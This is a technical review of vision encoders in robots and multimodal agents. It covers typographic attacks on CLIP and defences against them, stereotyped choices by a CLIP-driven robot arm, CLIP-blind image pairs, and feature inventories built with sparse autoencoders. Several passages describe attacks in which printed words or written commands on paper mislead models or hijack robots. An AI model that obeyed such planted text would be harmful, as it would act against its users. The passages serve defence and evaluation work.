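| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

Photos of real handwritten notes are a fairer test, because the team had chosen the heads using pasted words. On three collections of such photos, Dyslexify raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points. On ordinary photos, accuracy usually fell by less than one point, and at most by 1.7. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, pasted words had lowered accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it back to 81.4%.

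Dyslexify's main drawback is that the model's ability to read fell by 8 to 30 points across the tests, so it does not suit a robot that has to read labels. Some of the weakness also remains. Photos with pasted words still scored 6 to 14 points below ordinary ones, although part of that gap may be because the words cover some of the object.

A simpler defence, using software to find and blur the text in each photo before CLIP processes it, was more accurate than Dyslexify at all five sizes in the same test. It changed accuracy on ordinary photos by at most 0.3 points. However, blurring has to run on every camera image, while Dyslexify adds no work once the heads are turned off. A third defence, Defense-Prefix, trains an extra word to put before each class name. On ViT-L, it did better than Dyslexify on one of the three collections of handwritten notes and worse on the other two.

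Dyslexify's most serious limit for robots is that it protects only the class token. Most VLAs pass the patch vectors to the language model, and those vectors still contain the text. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore switched off the output of selected heads for every patch. They report that this substantially improved several VLMs' answers to questions about images with misleading words, but they did not test it on a robot.

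In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a later method that switches off an attention head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on images without text. They report that it barely reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The method would not help a robot that needs to read, because it suppresses text when text is in view.

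### Defences outside the encoder

Instructions to ignore text have had mixed results. Westerhoff and colleagues added a warning about typographic attacks to the question, but VLMs were misled about as often as before. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, which studied written commands rather than wrong labels, reports that prompts stopped 75% to 100% of attacks, a second verification step 85% to 100%, and masking all text 100%. This may be because a language model can recognise a stray command as irrelevant, while a warning about a wrong label comes too late if the encoder has already mixed the word with the object. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) gives the instruction to the vision encoder and reports significantly better accuracy on images with misleading words.

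Iranmanesh and Liu propose changing the robot instead of the encoder. The robot could store a label only after confirming it from several angles, treat any crop with printed text as suspect, or classify the object again just before grasping it. They did not test these ideas. Classifying the object again with the same CLIP model would probably repeat the mistake, because the sticker was still in view at the moment of the grasp. A second classifier without CLIP's sensitivity to text would be a better check.

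### Do robot models built on SigLIP have the same weakness?

SigLIP is less sensitive to written words than OpenAI's CLIP, but they still affect it. The table shows results from Westerhoff and colleagues for two encoders and for VLMs built on them or on a variant.

| Model | Encoder | Writing painted over | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L (336 pixels) | OpenAI CLIP | 99.2% | 33.9% |
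| SigLIP, 400 million parameters (384 pixels) | SigLIP | 99.7% | 85.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | OpenAI CLIP | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | OpenAI CLIP | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | SigLIP variant | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | SigLIP variant | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | SigLIP variant | 97.4% | 81.7% |

Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the smaller LLaVA and Gemma 3 models do badly because their encoders are weak, particularly OpenAI's. But OpenAI's encoder cannot explain the Gemma 3 results, because Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP variant. All three Gemma 3 models also share an encoder, yet their accuracy when the writing is visible differs by up to 30 points. The language model must therefore matter a great deal, and a fairly robust encoder does not guarantee a robust system.

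In one experiment, training LLaVA with a more robust CLIP encoder did not make the full system less vulnerable to writing in photos. The new encoder by itself scored 74.8% on photos with writing, compared with 33.9% for the original encoder. But the system trained with it still fell from 89.7% to 45.5% when the writing was visible, while the original LLaVA fell from 97.2% to 54.7%. The new system was also worse on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers tried only one replacement encoder and did not tune the training.

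These results suggest that the SigLIP-based VLAs of 2026 could have the same weakness, because π0.7 takes its encoder from Gemma 3, and many VLAs use small language models. However, the results do not show that a VLA would reach for the wrong object, because a VLA outputs movements instead of choosing between two names, and training on robot data may change how it uses text. If printed words seldom vary in that data, training is unlikely to remove the sensitivity, as with the yellow squares. Iranmanesh and Liu write that OpenVLA and other SigLIP-based models inherit the weakness, but they tested none of them.

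## Stereotypes about people in a robot arm driven by CLIP

Some requests have no right answer in the image, unlike the one in the sticker experiment, where the house contained a real cup. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) told a simulated robot arm to pack "the criminal block" or "the doctor block" when the only blocks on the table carried passport-style photos of people. Nothing in the photos showed anyone's job or criminal record. The arm usually packed a block anyway, and how often it packed each one depended on the race and gender of the person pictured.

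### The experiment

Hundt and colleagues tested CLIPort, a method for picking up and placing objects on a table. They used the trained model that its developers had released, including its frozen CLIP encoder, and changed only the objects and the commands.

The photos came from the Chicago Face Database, which contains photos of 597 people in grey shirts who classified themselves as Asian, Black, Latina/o or White, and as male or female. In each trial, the software put two cubes at random positions near a brown box. Each cube had one person's photo on every side, with a randomly coloured background, and the two people came from different race-gender groups. The arm could then make up to three moves.

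Every command had the form "pack the [description] block in the brown box". The descriptions in the 62 commands included races, genders, religions, jobs, colours, crime words, slurs, and judgements such as "good" and "ugly". Hundt and colleagues ran 1.3 million trials. The simulated suction cup could hold any object, so a poor grip is unlikely to explain the differences.

The main measure was the *placement rate*, the share of a group's blocks that ended up in the box. The researchers compared groups with Welch's t-test, which tests whether two averages differ without assuming that both groups vary equally. They also applied the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when there are many comparisons.

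### Differences by race and gender

The table shows placement rates averaged over all the commands.

| Group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Black | 37.5% | 46.5% |
| Latina/o | 40.8% | 48.6% |
| White | 44.5% | 49.0% |

The arm packed men's blocks more often than women's in every racial group, and it packed Black women's blocks least often. Hundt and colleagues describe a racial ranking, from most to least often packed, of White, Asian, Latina/o and Black, but the rates for White and Asian men did not differ significantly.

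Of the 28 pairs of groups, 27 differed significantly, but there were so many trials that even a gap of 0.45 percentage points between Latino and White men counted as significant. Each person's photo appeared in roughly 4,400 trials, and each group contained only 52 to 104 people. If the tests treated every trial as independent, they overstated how well the results would generalize to other faces. The gaps of 9 to 12 points between Black women and most groups of men are more informative than the p-values.

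The researchers compared commands to look for specific stereotypes. The next table gives some of the results as a percentage of the rate for White men under the same command.

| Description in the command | White women | Latina women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("pack the block") | 95.8 | 87.3 | 80.4 | 97.0 |
| "person" | 79.0 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 87.9 |
| "doctor" | 83.5 | 80.1 | 77.7 | 93.8 |
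| "homemaker" | 92.4 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| "criminal" | 88.6 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 106.4 |

The "homemaker" result is the clearest evidence that the command's wording affects which blocks the robot chooses. Black women's blocks went into the box 80% as often as White men's when the command didn't describe anyone, but equally often when it specified a homemaker. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

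The evidence for the other stereotypes is weaker. In the paper's best-known example, the arm chose Black men more often for "criminal" than for "person". But the figure of 106.4 has a margin of error of ±18.5, and the paper's appendix does not mark the increase as significant (p = 0.10). As Hundt and colleagues report, the arm put women's blocks in the box less often than White men's when the command was for a doctor. However, the gap was even larger for "person", so it may not reflect an association between doctors and men in particular.

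### How a small difference decides the action

CLIPort has two image-processing branches. According to *CLIPort* (2021), one uses colour and depth to learn where to grasp, and is trained from scratch. The other passes the colour image through CLIP's frozen ResNet-50. CLIP's text encoder turns the command into 1,024 numbers, which the network compresses and multiplies with the image features. The branches together give every pixel a score Q, and the arm picks at the pixel with the highest score:

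$$(u^*, v^*) = \arg\max_{(u,v)} Q(u,v \mid \text{image}, \text{command})$$

The policy acts on the highest-scoring pixel in the image, however low that score is, and has no output for "none of these". The robot therefore tries to pick something up even when nothing on the table fits the command.

A slight bias can determine an action, as in a simplified policy that gives each block one similarity score and packs the block with the higher score. Suppose the command is "pack the criminal block", and the two blocks score 0.212 and 0.208. Both scores are low, and the difference of 0.004 is not evidence of criminality, but the policy still packs the first block.

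Over many trials, the scores also vary with the person, the background and the position. Suppose the average gap between two groups is 0.004, and each score varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 0.010. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the chance that the favoured group's block scores higher is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.004}{0.010\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.28) \approx 0.61$$

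where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The policy therefore picks the favoured group first in 61% of trials and the other group in 39%.

The same bias is almost invisible when the command has a clear answer. For the command "pack the yellow block", a yellow block might score 0.300 and a blue one 0.200. Subtracting 0.004 from the yellow block's score leaves a gap of 0.096, still almost seven times its typical variation. The policy chooses correctly nearly every time, so a benchmark with coloured blocks would not reveal the bias.

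### Did the bias come from CLIP?

The robot shows the bias, which meets one part of the three-part test of inheritance. There is also good evidence that CLIP itself contains stereotypes, though Hundt and colleagues relied on earlier work for that evidence and did not test CLIP separately on their photos and commands. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reviews several such findings, including that CLIP associates "knowledgeable" with men and reproduces people's impressions of who looks trustworthy.

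The study does not meet the remaining part of the test, because Hundt and colleagues did not run a robot without CLIP. They call their results and analysis definitive evidence that injustice encoded in CLIP can transfer to robots, which is too strong a claim without that comparison. Even when the command was simply "pack the block", the robot packed Black women's blocks only 80% as often as White men's. This gap could come from CLIP's image features or from the branch trained from scratch, which may have learned to prefer certain colours or contrasts.

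CLIPort's developers had already built a suitable comparison, a version with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and a separate language model in place of CLIP. After training on 1,000 demonstrations, it scored 73.7 out of 100 at packing groups of unfamiliar household objects, compared with 81.5 for CLIPort. They had also tested a version with no language input. Running both versions on the face blocks would have shown how much of the bias depended on CLIP and how much on the commands. The replacement encoders could have had their own biases, but a similar pattern in all the versions would have been evidence against CLIP as the source.

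### Should a robot obey such commands at all?

Hundt and colleagues argue that a safe robot should refuse to pack a "criminal block", because choosing any block would mean judging character from a face, a discredited practice called physiognomy. This is their answer to the objection that the commands are artificial and nobody needs a robot to carry them out. They compare CLIPort, which they count as refusing in 33% of trials, with a switched-off robot, which "refuses" 100% of the time but would also "refuse" every useful command. CLIPort has no means of refusing, so those trials are better described as failures to pack a block.

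Their more practical examples do not depend on strange commands. A child might ask a toy robot for the doctor doll. A warehouse robot might handle hair products less reliably when the box shows a Black woman, which would make those products more expensive to ship. The result for "pack the block" supports the second example, because that command requires no judgement about the person. However, the result comes from one policy in simulation, and the researchers chose not to move on to a physical robot after finding the bias.

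Researchers also disagree about which commands a robot should refuse. Hundt and colleagues include requests for a "man" or "woman" block, because appearance does not establish a person's identity. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) treats perceived gender and race as visible, so a system may answer requests about them, but it should refuse requests about religion, nationality or criminality.

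### Person detectors that miss some people more often

A robot can also treat people unequally without being asked to choose between them. Mobile robots use person detectors to avoid collisions, and a detector misses anyone who scores below its detection threshold, so even a small difference in scores can matter. If the threshold is 0.50, the robot detects an adult who scores 0.52 but misses a child who scores 0.48.

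The evidence of bias is strongest for children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that leading pedestrian detectors performed clearly worse on children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four datasets and found that the miss rate was on average 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The difference was significant in 30 of the 32 detector-dataset combinations.

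Findings on gender and skin tone are mixed. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits in which the person detectors used in social robots missed women and darker-skinned people more often. But *Bias Behind the Wheel* found similar average miss rates for women and men, and for people with darker and lighter skin.

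These audits show that performance is unequal, but not that the encoder causes the difference. Children take up fewer pixels than adults at the same distance, and small figures are harder to detect with any encoder. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) therefore compares miss rates between groups whose figures are about the same height in the image. Showing that an encoder is responsible would also require training the same detector with different encoders.

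### Newer encoders

Azizi and colleagues ran the closest parallel to the block experiment on newer encoders, though without a robot. They studied SteerViT, which adds trainable layers to a frozen vision encoder so that a written prompt directs it to part of an image. It outputs a heatmap whose values always add up to 1, so it has to assign weight somewhere in the image.

The researchers arranged four faces in a grid and rotated their positions to cancel out any preference for a corner. When the grid showed two women and two men, the system selected a woman for "the person" only 15.4% of the time, while a fair rate would be 50%. When it showed four people of different races, the system selected the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for crime words than for job titles. When it showed four women of different races, the system selected the Black woman for "the man" 75.6% of the time,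 compared with 25% by chance.

Those figures are for SteerViT built on DINOv2. The two racial effects also appeared in versions built on other encoders, including the SigLIP family that most VLAs use.

| Encoder in SteerViT | Extra selection of the Black person for crime words | "The man" selects the Black woman |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 9.2 points | 75.6% |
| MAE | 3.0 points | 62.6% |
| SigLIP | 4.5 points | 55.2% |
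| SigLIP 2 | 4.3 points | 46.8% |
| No bias | 0 points | 25% |

Azizi and colleagues traced this bias to the added layers, although it looks inherited. When they switched those layers off, the DINOv2 version favoured neither men nor the Black woman. When they gave the real prompt to only the last two added layers and "the person" to the others, 93% of the crime effect remained.

The original DINOv2 embeddings still contained information that the added layers could use. A linear probe on them identified perceived gender with 90% accuracy and perceived race, from seven categories, with 61% accuracy. A team could therefore start with an encoder that shows no preference and introduce a preference by training the system to follow language. It is unclear how the crime association arose, because "criminal" and "thief" never appeared in SteerViT's training captions, and its text encoder did not link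 crime words to Black people.

Systems built on CLIP can also differ in their biases. CLIPSeg, which uses CLIP to outline whatever a prompt names, had almost no racial bias for crime words (−0.1 points) and selected the Black woman for "the man" 25.3% of the time. But it had stronger gender stereotypes about jobs than the main SteerViT model. CLIP's known stereotypes alone are not enough to predict a system's behaviour, which makes the missing comparison in the robot study more important.

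Azizi and colleagues also tested the remedy that Hundt and colleagues proposed. They gave SteerViT an extra output for "none of these" and trained it to use that output for absent objects and for traits that a photo cannot show. At the standard threshold, it refused 99.8% of requests with sensitive words from its training and 62% of requests with sensitive words it had not been trained on. It never refused requests for people or jobs that were visible.

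A version trained only to refuse was still biased, selecting the Black woman for "the man" 69.9% of the time. When the researchers also trained the model to spread its heatmap evenly over people whom the prompt did not distinguish, the rate fell to 29.4%, and the crime effect fell from 9.2 to 1.4 points. The improvement was smaller on real photos of groups, where the crime effect fell only from 2.6 to 1.8 points.

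Large VLMs show stereotypes too. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) reports that these models associate healthcare jobs with particular ages, genders and races. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes a test in which a model must pick which of two people earns more, is better educated or seems safer to approach. Both images are edited versions of the same photo, so clothing and background cannot explain the choice. The same technique would improve the block experiment, where the faces differed in more than race and gender.

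Nobody appears to have repeated the block experiment on a VLA. A VLA could show a similar bias because OpenVLA, for example, must output a movement at every step, even when no object fits the instruction. But training on robot data may change a VLA's responses, so neither the CLIPort nor the SteerViT results can predict how often it would pick one person's block over another's.

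## Differences the encoder cannot see, passed on to multimodal agents

An embedding can also lack information the task needs, such as which way a mug's handle points. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for such gaps by searching for *CLIP-blind pairs*, photos that differ visibly but have almost the same CLIP embedding.

### Finding the pairs

To find photos that differ visibly, the researchers used a second encoder, DINOv2, which learns without captions. They computed embeddings with both encoders for photos from ImageNet and from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images. They then compared photos by the cosine similarity of their embeddings,

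$$\cos(e, e') = \frac{e \cdot e'}{\lVert e \rVert\, \lVert e' \rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A pair qualified if its similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

Tong and colleagues inspected the pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. They called this test MMVP and used GPT-4 to sort its questions into nine kinds of difference. For a second test, MMVP-VLM, they collected 15 pairs of each kind and had ten CLIP-type encoders match the two photos in each pair to two captions. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

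| Kind of difference | Example | OpenAI CLIP (336 pixels) | SigLIP (384 pixels) | Best of ten encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Which way a school bus faces | 0.0% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| Specific features | Whether a certain element is present | 20.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| State | Whether a flag is blowing in the wind | 40.0% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Count | How many objects there are | 20.0% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
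| Position | Where one object is relative to another | 6.7% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Colour | What colour an object is | 20.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Structure | What physical form an object has | 33.3% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Text | Which words or symbols appear | 6.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Viewpoint | Where the camera was | 33.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

Larger encoders and more training data helped mainly with colour and state. The largest encoder, with 5 billion parameters, averaged 33.3%, while SigLIP averaged 37.0% with less than a fifth as many parameters. The figures for single rows are rough, because each pair accounts for 6.7 points. The comparison is also unfair to OpenAI's CLIP, because the researchers used one of its versions to select the pairs.

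Ordinary encoder scores are weak indicators of these gaps. Among encoders that recognised more than 80% of ImageNet photos, those with higher accuracy did not reliably score higher on MMVP-VLM. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combined 70 encoders with three language models and found that linear-probe scores only moderately predicted the ranking of the finished systems, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

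### Do language models built on CLIP fail on the same pairs?

In MMVP, a system gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both photos. Guessing between two options gives 25%, but a system that gives the same answer for both photos scores 0% when the correct answers differ. A score well below 25% therefore suggests that the system is not using the difference at all.

LLaVA, an open VLM built on CLIP, scored 5.5%, and its successor LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's best model for images, scored 38.7%. Four human volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. If that figure counts single questions rather than pairs, and their errors were independent, their score for pairs would be about 92%. Swapping the order of the answer options barely changed GPT-4V's score (40.3%), so a preference for the first or second option does not explain its errors.

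Tong and colleagues also checked whether VLMs did worst on the kinds of difference that CLIP handled worst. Across the nine kinds, the correlation with CLIP's scores was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, another VLM built on CLIP. They took this as evidence that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to VLMs. But the correlation was 0.79 for Bard and 0.72 for Gemini, two Google systems not known to use CLIP. Some kinds of question may be hard for any model, which would produce the same correlation even if the VLMs inherited nothing from CLIP.

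### Lost information and information that is hard to read

If two photos have exactly the same embedding e, no later component can tell them apart. The rest of the system computes some function g(e, q) of the embedding and a question q, so the result is the same for both photos. Training the language model further may improve its guesses, for example if most dogs in photos face left, but it cannot make the system answer differently for the two photos.

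CLIP-blind pairs have similar but not identical embeddings. For example, the vectors (0.99, 0.14) and (0.99, −0.14) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, high enough to count as a blind pair, but a classifier can separate them perfectly by checking the sign of the second number. High similarity shows only that the difference is small compared with everything else in the embedding.

Tong and colleagues also compared only CLIP's summary vectors, whereas LLaVA uses the vectors for all the patches. Suppose an image has two patches, and the encoder outputs (1, 0) for a mug and (0, 1) for a plate. With the mug on the left, the patch vectors are (1, 0) then (0, 1). With the plate on the left, they are (0, 1) then (1, 0). Averaging gives (0.5, 0.5) both times, so the summary loses the order. A language model that receives both vectors in sequence can recover it. CLIP's summary vector is not a plain average,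 but it can lose information in a similar way.

*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tested this explanation on pairs of photos that differ only in how two objects are arranged. On one set of left-right pairs, CLIP matched both photos to their captions 1.9% of the time. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same CLIP encoder with frozen weights, succeeded 93.2% of the time, so the missing information must have been in the patch vectors. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary vector alone, it scored 8.7%, while a version trained the same way on the patch vectors scored 68.9%.

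Access to the patches alone was not enough. Li and colleagues gave CLIP's matching procedure the patch vectors and information about their order, and its score on the left-right pairs rose only to 22.3%. They also converted LLaVA-1.5 into a system that, like CLIP, outputs one vector per image. It scored 95.1% when it received the question along with the image, and 0% when it received only the image. A vector computed without the question has to serve every possible question, and apparently it leaves out left and right.

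Even with the patch vectors, LLaVA-1.5 scored only 36.0% on MMVP under Li and colleagues' scoring method. The remaining errors could come from information that the encoder lost or that the language model did not use. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found clear cases of unused information. On six visual tasks, such as finding the point in one image that corresponds to a point in another, VLMs often did no better than guessing, even though their encoders had the information. Probes at every layer of the VLM were about as accurate as probes on the encoder, so the information was still present throughout the VLM.

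A failed probe is harder to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes probes on 14 frozen encoders and warns that failure does not prove that the information is missing. Those probes used the average of the patch vectors, and averaging can discard information that the separate vectors contain, as in the mug example.

### Combining two encoders

To remedy this, Tong and colleagues added DINOv2 to LLaVA. They first took weighted averages of the CLIP and DINOv2 vectors. With a 75% weight on DINOv2, the MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but the score on a test of following instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8. With DINOv2 alone, the scores were 13.4% and 68.5. CLIP's vectors were presumably easier for the language model to use because CLIP was trained with captions.

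The DINOv2-only version provides the comparison that the three-part test of inheritance requires. It did better than the CLIP-only version, so CLIP caused part of the failure. But its score of 13.4% is still below guessing, even though the researchers selected the pairs because DINOv2 gives them different embeddings. Much of the failure must therefore come from how the language model used the encoder's output.

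A second method avoided most of the trade-off. It gives each encoder its own projector and then interleaves the two sets of patch vectors in spatial order. This raised LLaVA's MMVP score to 16.7% without weakening its ability to follow instructions. With LLaVA-1.5, the score rose less, from 24.7% to 31.3%, or about ten more of the 150 pairs. The score on questions about text in images fell from 61.3 to 58.7. OpenVLA combines its two encoders in a similar way.

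The second encoder barely changed LLaVA-1.5's score (from 85.9 to 86.7) on POPE, a common test of whether a VLM reports objects that are not in the image. But POPE is a poor test of visual detail. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that randomly deleting 75% of the image vectors lowered two VLMs' accuracy on POPE by only about 3%.

### Newer models and harder tests

Scores on MMVP have risen sharply since 2024. Wizwand, a website that collects published results, lists a best accuracy of 86.3%, but it is unclear whether every entry was scored by pairs or by single questions. Researchers have since built harder tests of the same abilities.

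*BabyVision* (2026) has 388 questions of 22 types, including counting blocks and tracing lines. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults, according to the benchmark's conference page. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 22.2% for the best open model, a large Qwen3-VL. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues' *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) uses questions that chatbots failed in late 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 66.9% of its image questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 58.7%. No model exceeded 60% at counting objects.

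The newest results come from *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026), whose 2,876 questions were each answered correctly by three people before being included. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65.6% overall, 83.4% on telling similar things apart and 27.5% on counting, compared with 10.7% on counting for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The scoring is generous because a model gets three attempts at each question and needs only one correct answer. A model with a 30% chance of success at each attempt would also score about 66%, since 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66. However, the researchers removed questions that models already answered reliably, so the scores understate how well models handle ordinary images.

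None of these three benchmarks compares systems that differ only in encoder, resolution or training, so their results don't show what caused the improvement. Smaller experiments on open models give some indication of the cause. The table shows three changes to LLaVA that Tong and colleagues tested on MMVP.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Higher resolution (224 to 336 pixels) | 5.5% | 6.0% |
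| More training data and a newer language model (LLaVA to LLaVA-1.5) | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| A second encoder, DINOv2, in LLaVA-1.5 | 24.7% | 31.3% |

The largest gain came without a new encoder. LLaVA-1.5's final training stage used about 665,000 examples of questions and instructions, compared with 158,000 for LLaVA. LLaVA-1.5 also used a newer language model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

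Better encoders have brought smaller gains on these pairs. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trained three CLIP models to organise images more like DINOv2 does. Each then matched only three or four more of the 135 pairs in MMVP-VLM. Changing the encoder can make more difference on other tasks. In *VideoLLaMA 3* (2025), replacing a frozen CLIP with a frozen SigLIP raised the score on questions about documents from 24.9 to 31.3, though SigLIP also used a slightly higher resolution.

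Resolution matters most when the relevant detail is small. *QLIP* (2025) reports that changing how CLIP divides an image, without retraining anything, improved LLaVA's accuracy by 13.6% on V\*, a test of finding small details in large images. More pixels do little to help a model tell which way a dog is facing, because that is visible even at low resolution.

Some developers now train directly on near-identical images. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how ByteDance trained its model to play "spot the difference". Software repainted part of a photo or changed the width of a line in a drawing, and the model earned a reward for describing and locating the change. The report does not measure the effect of this training separately, so it does not show how much the method helps.

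### Agents that read screens

Software agents depend on small visual differences, such as whether a box is ticked or a button is greyed out. A tick box 16 pixels wide fills a quarter of the 32 × 32 pixel area that Qwen3-VL represents with one vector, and the tick itself fills less. If the software first shrinks the screenshot to half its width and height, the box fills a sixteenth. An encoder could plausibly lose the tick, but these sizes don't show that agents fail for this reason.

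Agents have become much better at operating computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Several studies of failures in screen-reading agents partly separate perception errors from planning errors.

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) divides failures into four types: bad plans, misread screens, ignorance of what an interface can do, and clicks that miss their target. A failure counts as a missed click only if the agent's written reasoning names the right target. This rule distinguishes clicking in the wrong place from choosing the wrong target, but it doesn't show which component caused the failure. If an agent writes that an empty checkbox is ticked, the encoder may have lost the difference between empty and ticked boxes, or the language model may have failed to use it, as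 in the experiments by Fu and colleagues.

*GUITAR* (2026) identifies a similar problem, in which agents miss what has changed from one screen to the next. *NaturalGAIA* (2025) reports that agents on mobile phones often give wrong coordinates when the screen is crowded, and that combining the image with data about the interface's structure reduces these errors. The agents were therefore not getting reliable positions from the image alone. This could be because the encoder records positions poorly or because the language model converts them badly into coordinates.

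Some apparent errors of perception have nothing to do with vision. For example, a pop-up can appear while an agent works out its next step, making its last screenshot out of date. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 88 of 335 failures to tools that gave the agent outdated information, described things that did not exist, or referred to the wrong part of the screen. In one case, which a better encoder would not have prevented, a phone agent tried to tap element 70 when the software had detected only 66.

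None of these four studies traces a misread icon, state or position to the encoder. Researchers could test for this by taking pairs of screenshots that differ only in whether one checkbox is ticked and training a probe on the encoder's separate patch vectors. If the probe can tell the screenshots apart but the agent cannot, the fault lies after the encoder. If the probe fails too, replacing the encoder and retraining the agent in the same way would show whether the encoder caused the error. Supplying the checkbox's state as text would test planning separately, because if the agent still clicks the wrong button, a different encoder would not fix the problem.

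## An inventory of the features inside CLIP and DINOv2

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) separates an encoder's activity into thousands of features, and people or software then work out what each one responds to. A linear probe, by contrast, tests only for features chosen in advance. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs to catalogue 30,000 features in each of several CLIP models and measured how much individual features influence the model's output.

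### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single units in a network are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the network records more features than it has units, so that each feature is a direction spread across many units. An SAE is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Researchers train it on the vectors that a finished encoder produces, and it rewrites each vector x as

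$$x = \sum_{i} a_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

The vectors v_i form the *dictionary*. They have length 1 and are the same for every image. The activation a_i(x) is the strength of feature i in the image, b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the other terms leave out. To find the activations, a typical SAE subtracts b from x, multiplies the result by a learned weight matrix, and replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the matrix, the dictionary and b to make the error small.

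A dictionary with more directions than x has dimensions can reproduce x in countless ways, most of them meaningless, so the SAE has to use only a few entries at a time. A *top-k* SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. Dreyer and colleagues used k = 64, so their SAE describes each image with about 0.2% of the dictionary. The limit favours directions that many images share, but training doesn't ensure that a person would recognise what they represent.

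Suppose x has only two numbers, b is zero, and the dictionary has three entries: "mug" (1, 0), "printed text" (0, 1) and "bowl" (−0.6, 0.8). A photo of a mug with a small logo has the vector (3, 1). If the weight matrix contains the same three directions, the activations are 3 for the mug, 1 for the text and −0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = −1 for the bowl, which the SAE sets to 0. With k = 2, the SAE keeps the mug and the text and reproduces the vector exactly, as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1). With k = 1, it keeps only the mug and outputs (3, 0). The logo is then part of the error, and the inventory shows no text in this photo even though the encoder's vector includes it.

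### How a feature gets its name

Training produces numbered directions without names. To name a feature, Dreyer and colleagues collected the ImageNet photos that activated it most and averaged their embeddings from a second, smaller CLIP model. They then compared this average, x̄_j for feature j, with the text embedding t of every class name in the larger version of ImageNet:

$$s_j(t) = \cos(\bar{x}_j, t) - \cos(\bar{x}_j, t_{\text{empty}})$$

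The second term subtracts the similarity to an empty caption, so a name has to fit better than no words at all. The feature gets the name with the highest score.

A name chosen this way can easily be wrong. If all the top photos show dogs on lawns, the feature might respond to dogs, to lawns or to the two together. The naming model is also a CLIP model, and Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that it may have spurious correlations of its own.

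In one large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, 17,455 of the 30,000 features were active on at least 20 images. These features received 5,363 different names, while principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, gave fewer than 500. For most features, the images that activated them most strongly did not look much alike. Features with stronger activations usually had more similar top images (the correlation was 0.75), so the features that are easiest to interpret also tend to be the most influential.

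### Measuring a feature's contribution

CLIP's output y for an image and a caption is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The contribution of feature j is the amount by which y would fall if the feature's activation were zero:

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j = 0} \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

The exact version needs a separate calculation for every feature. The approximation on the right multiplies the activation by the slope of the output, and one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features.

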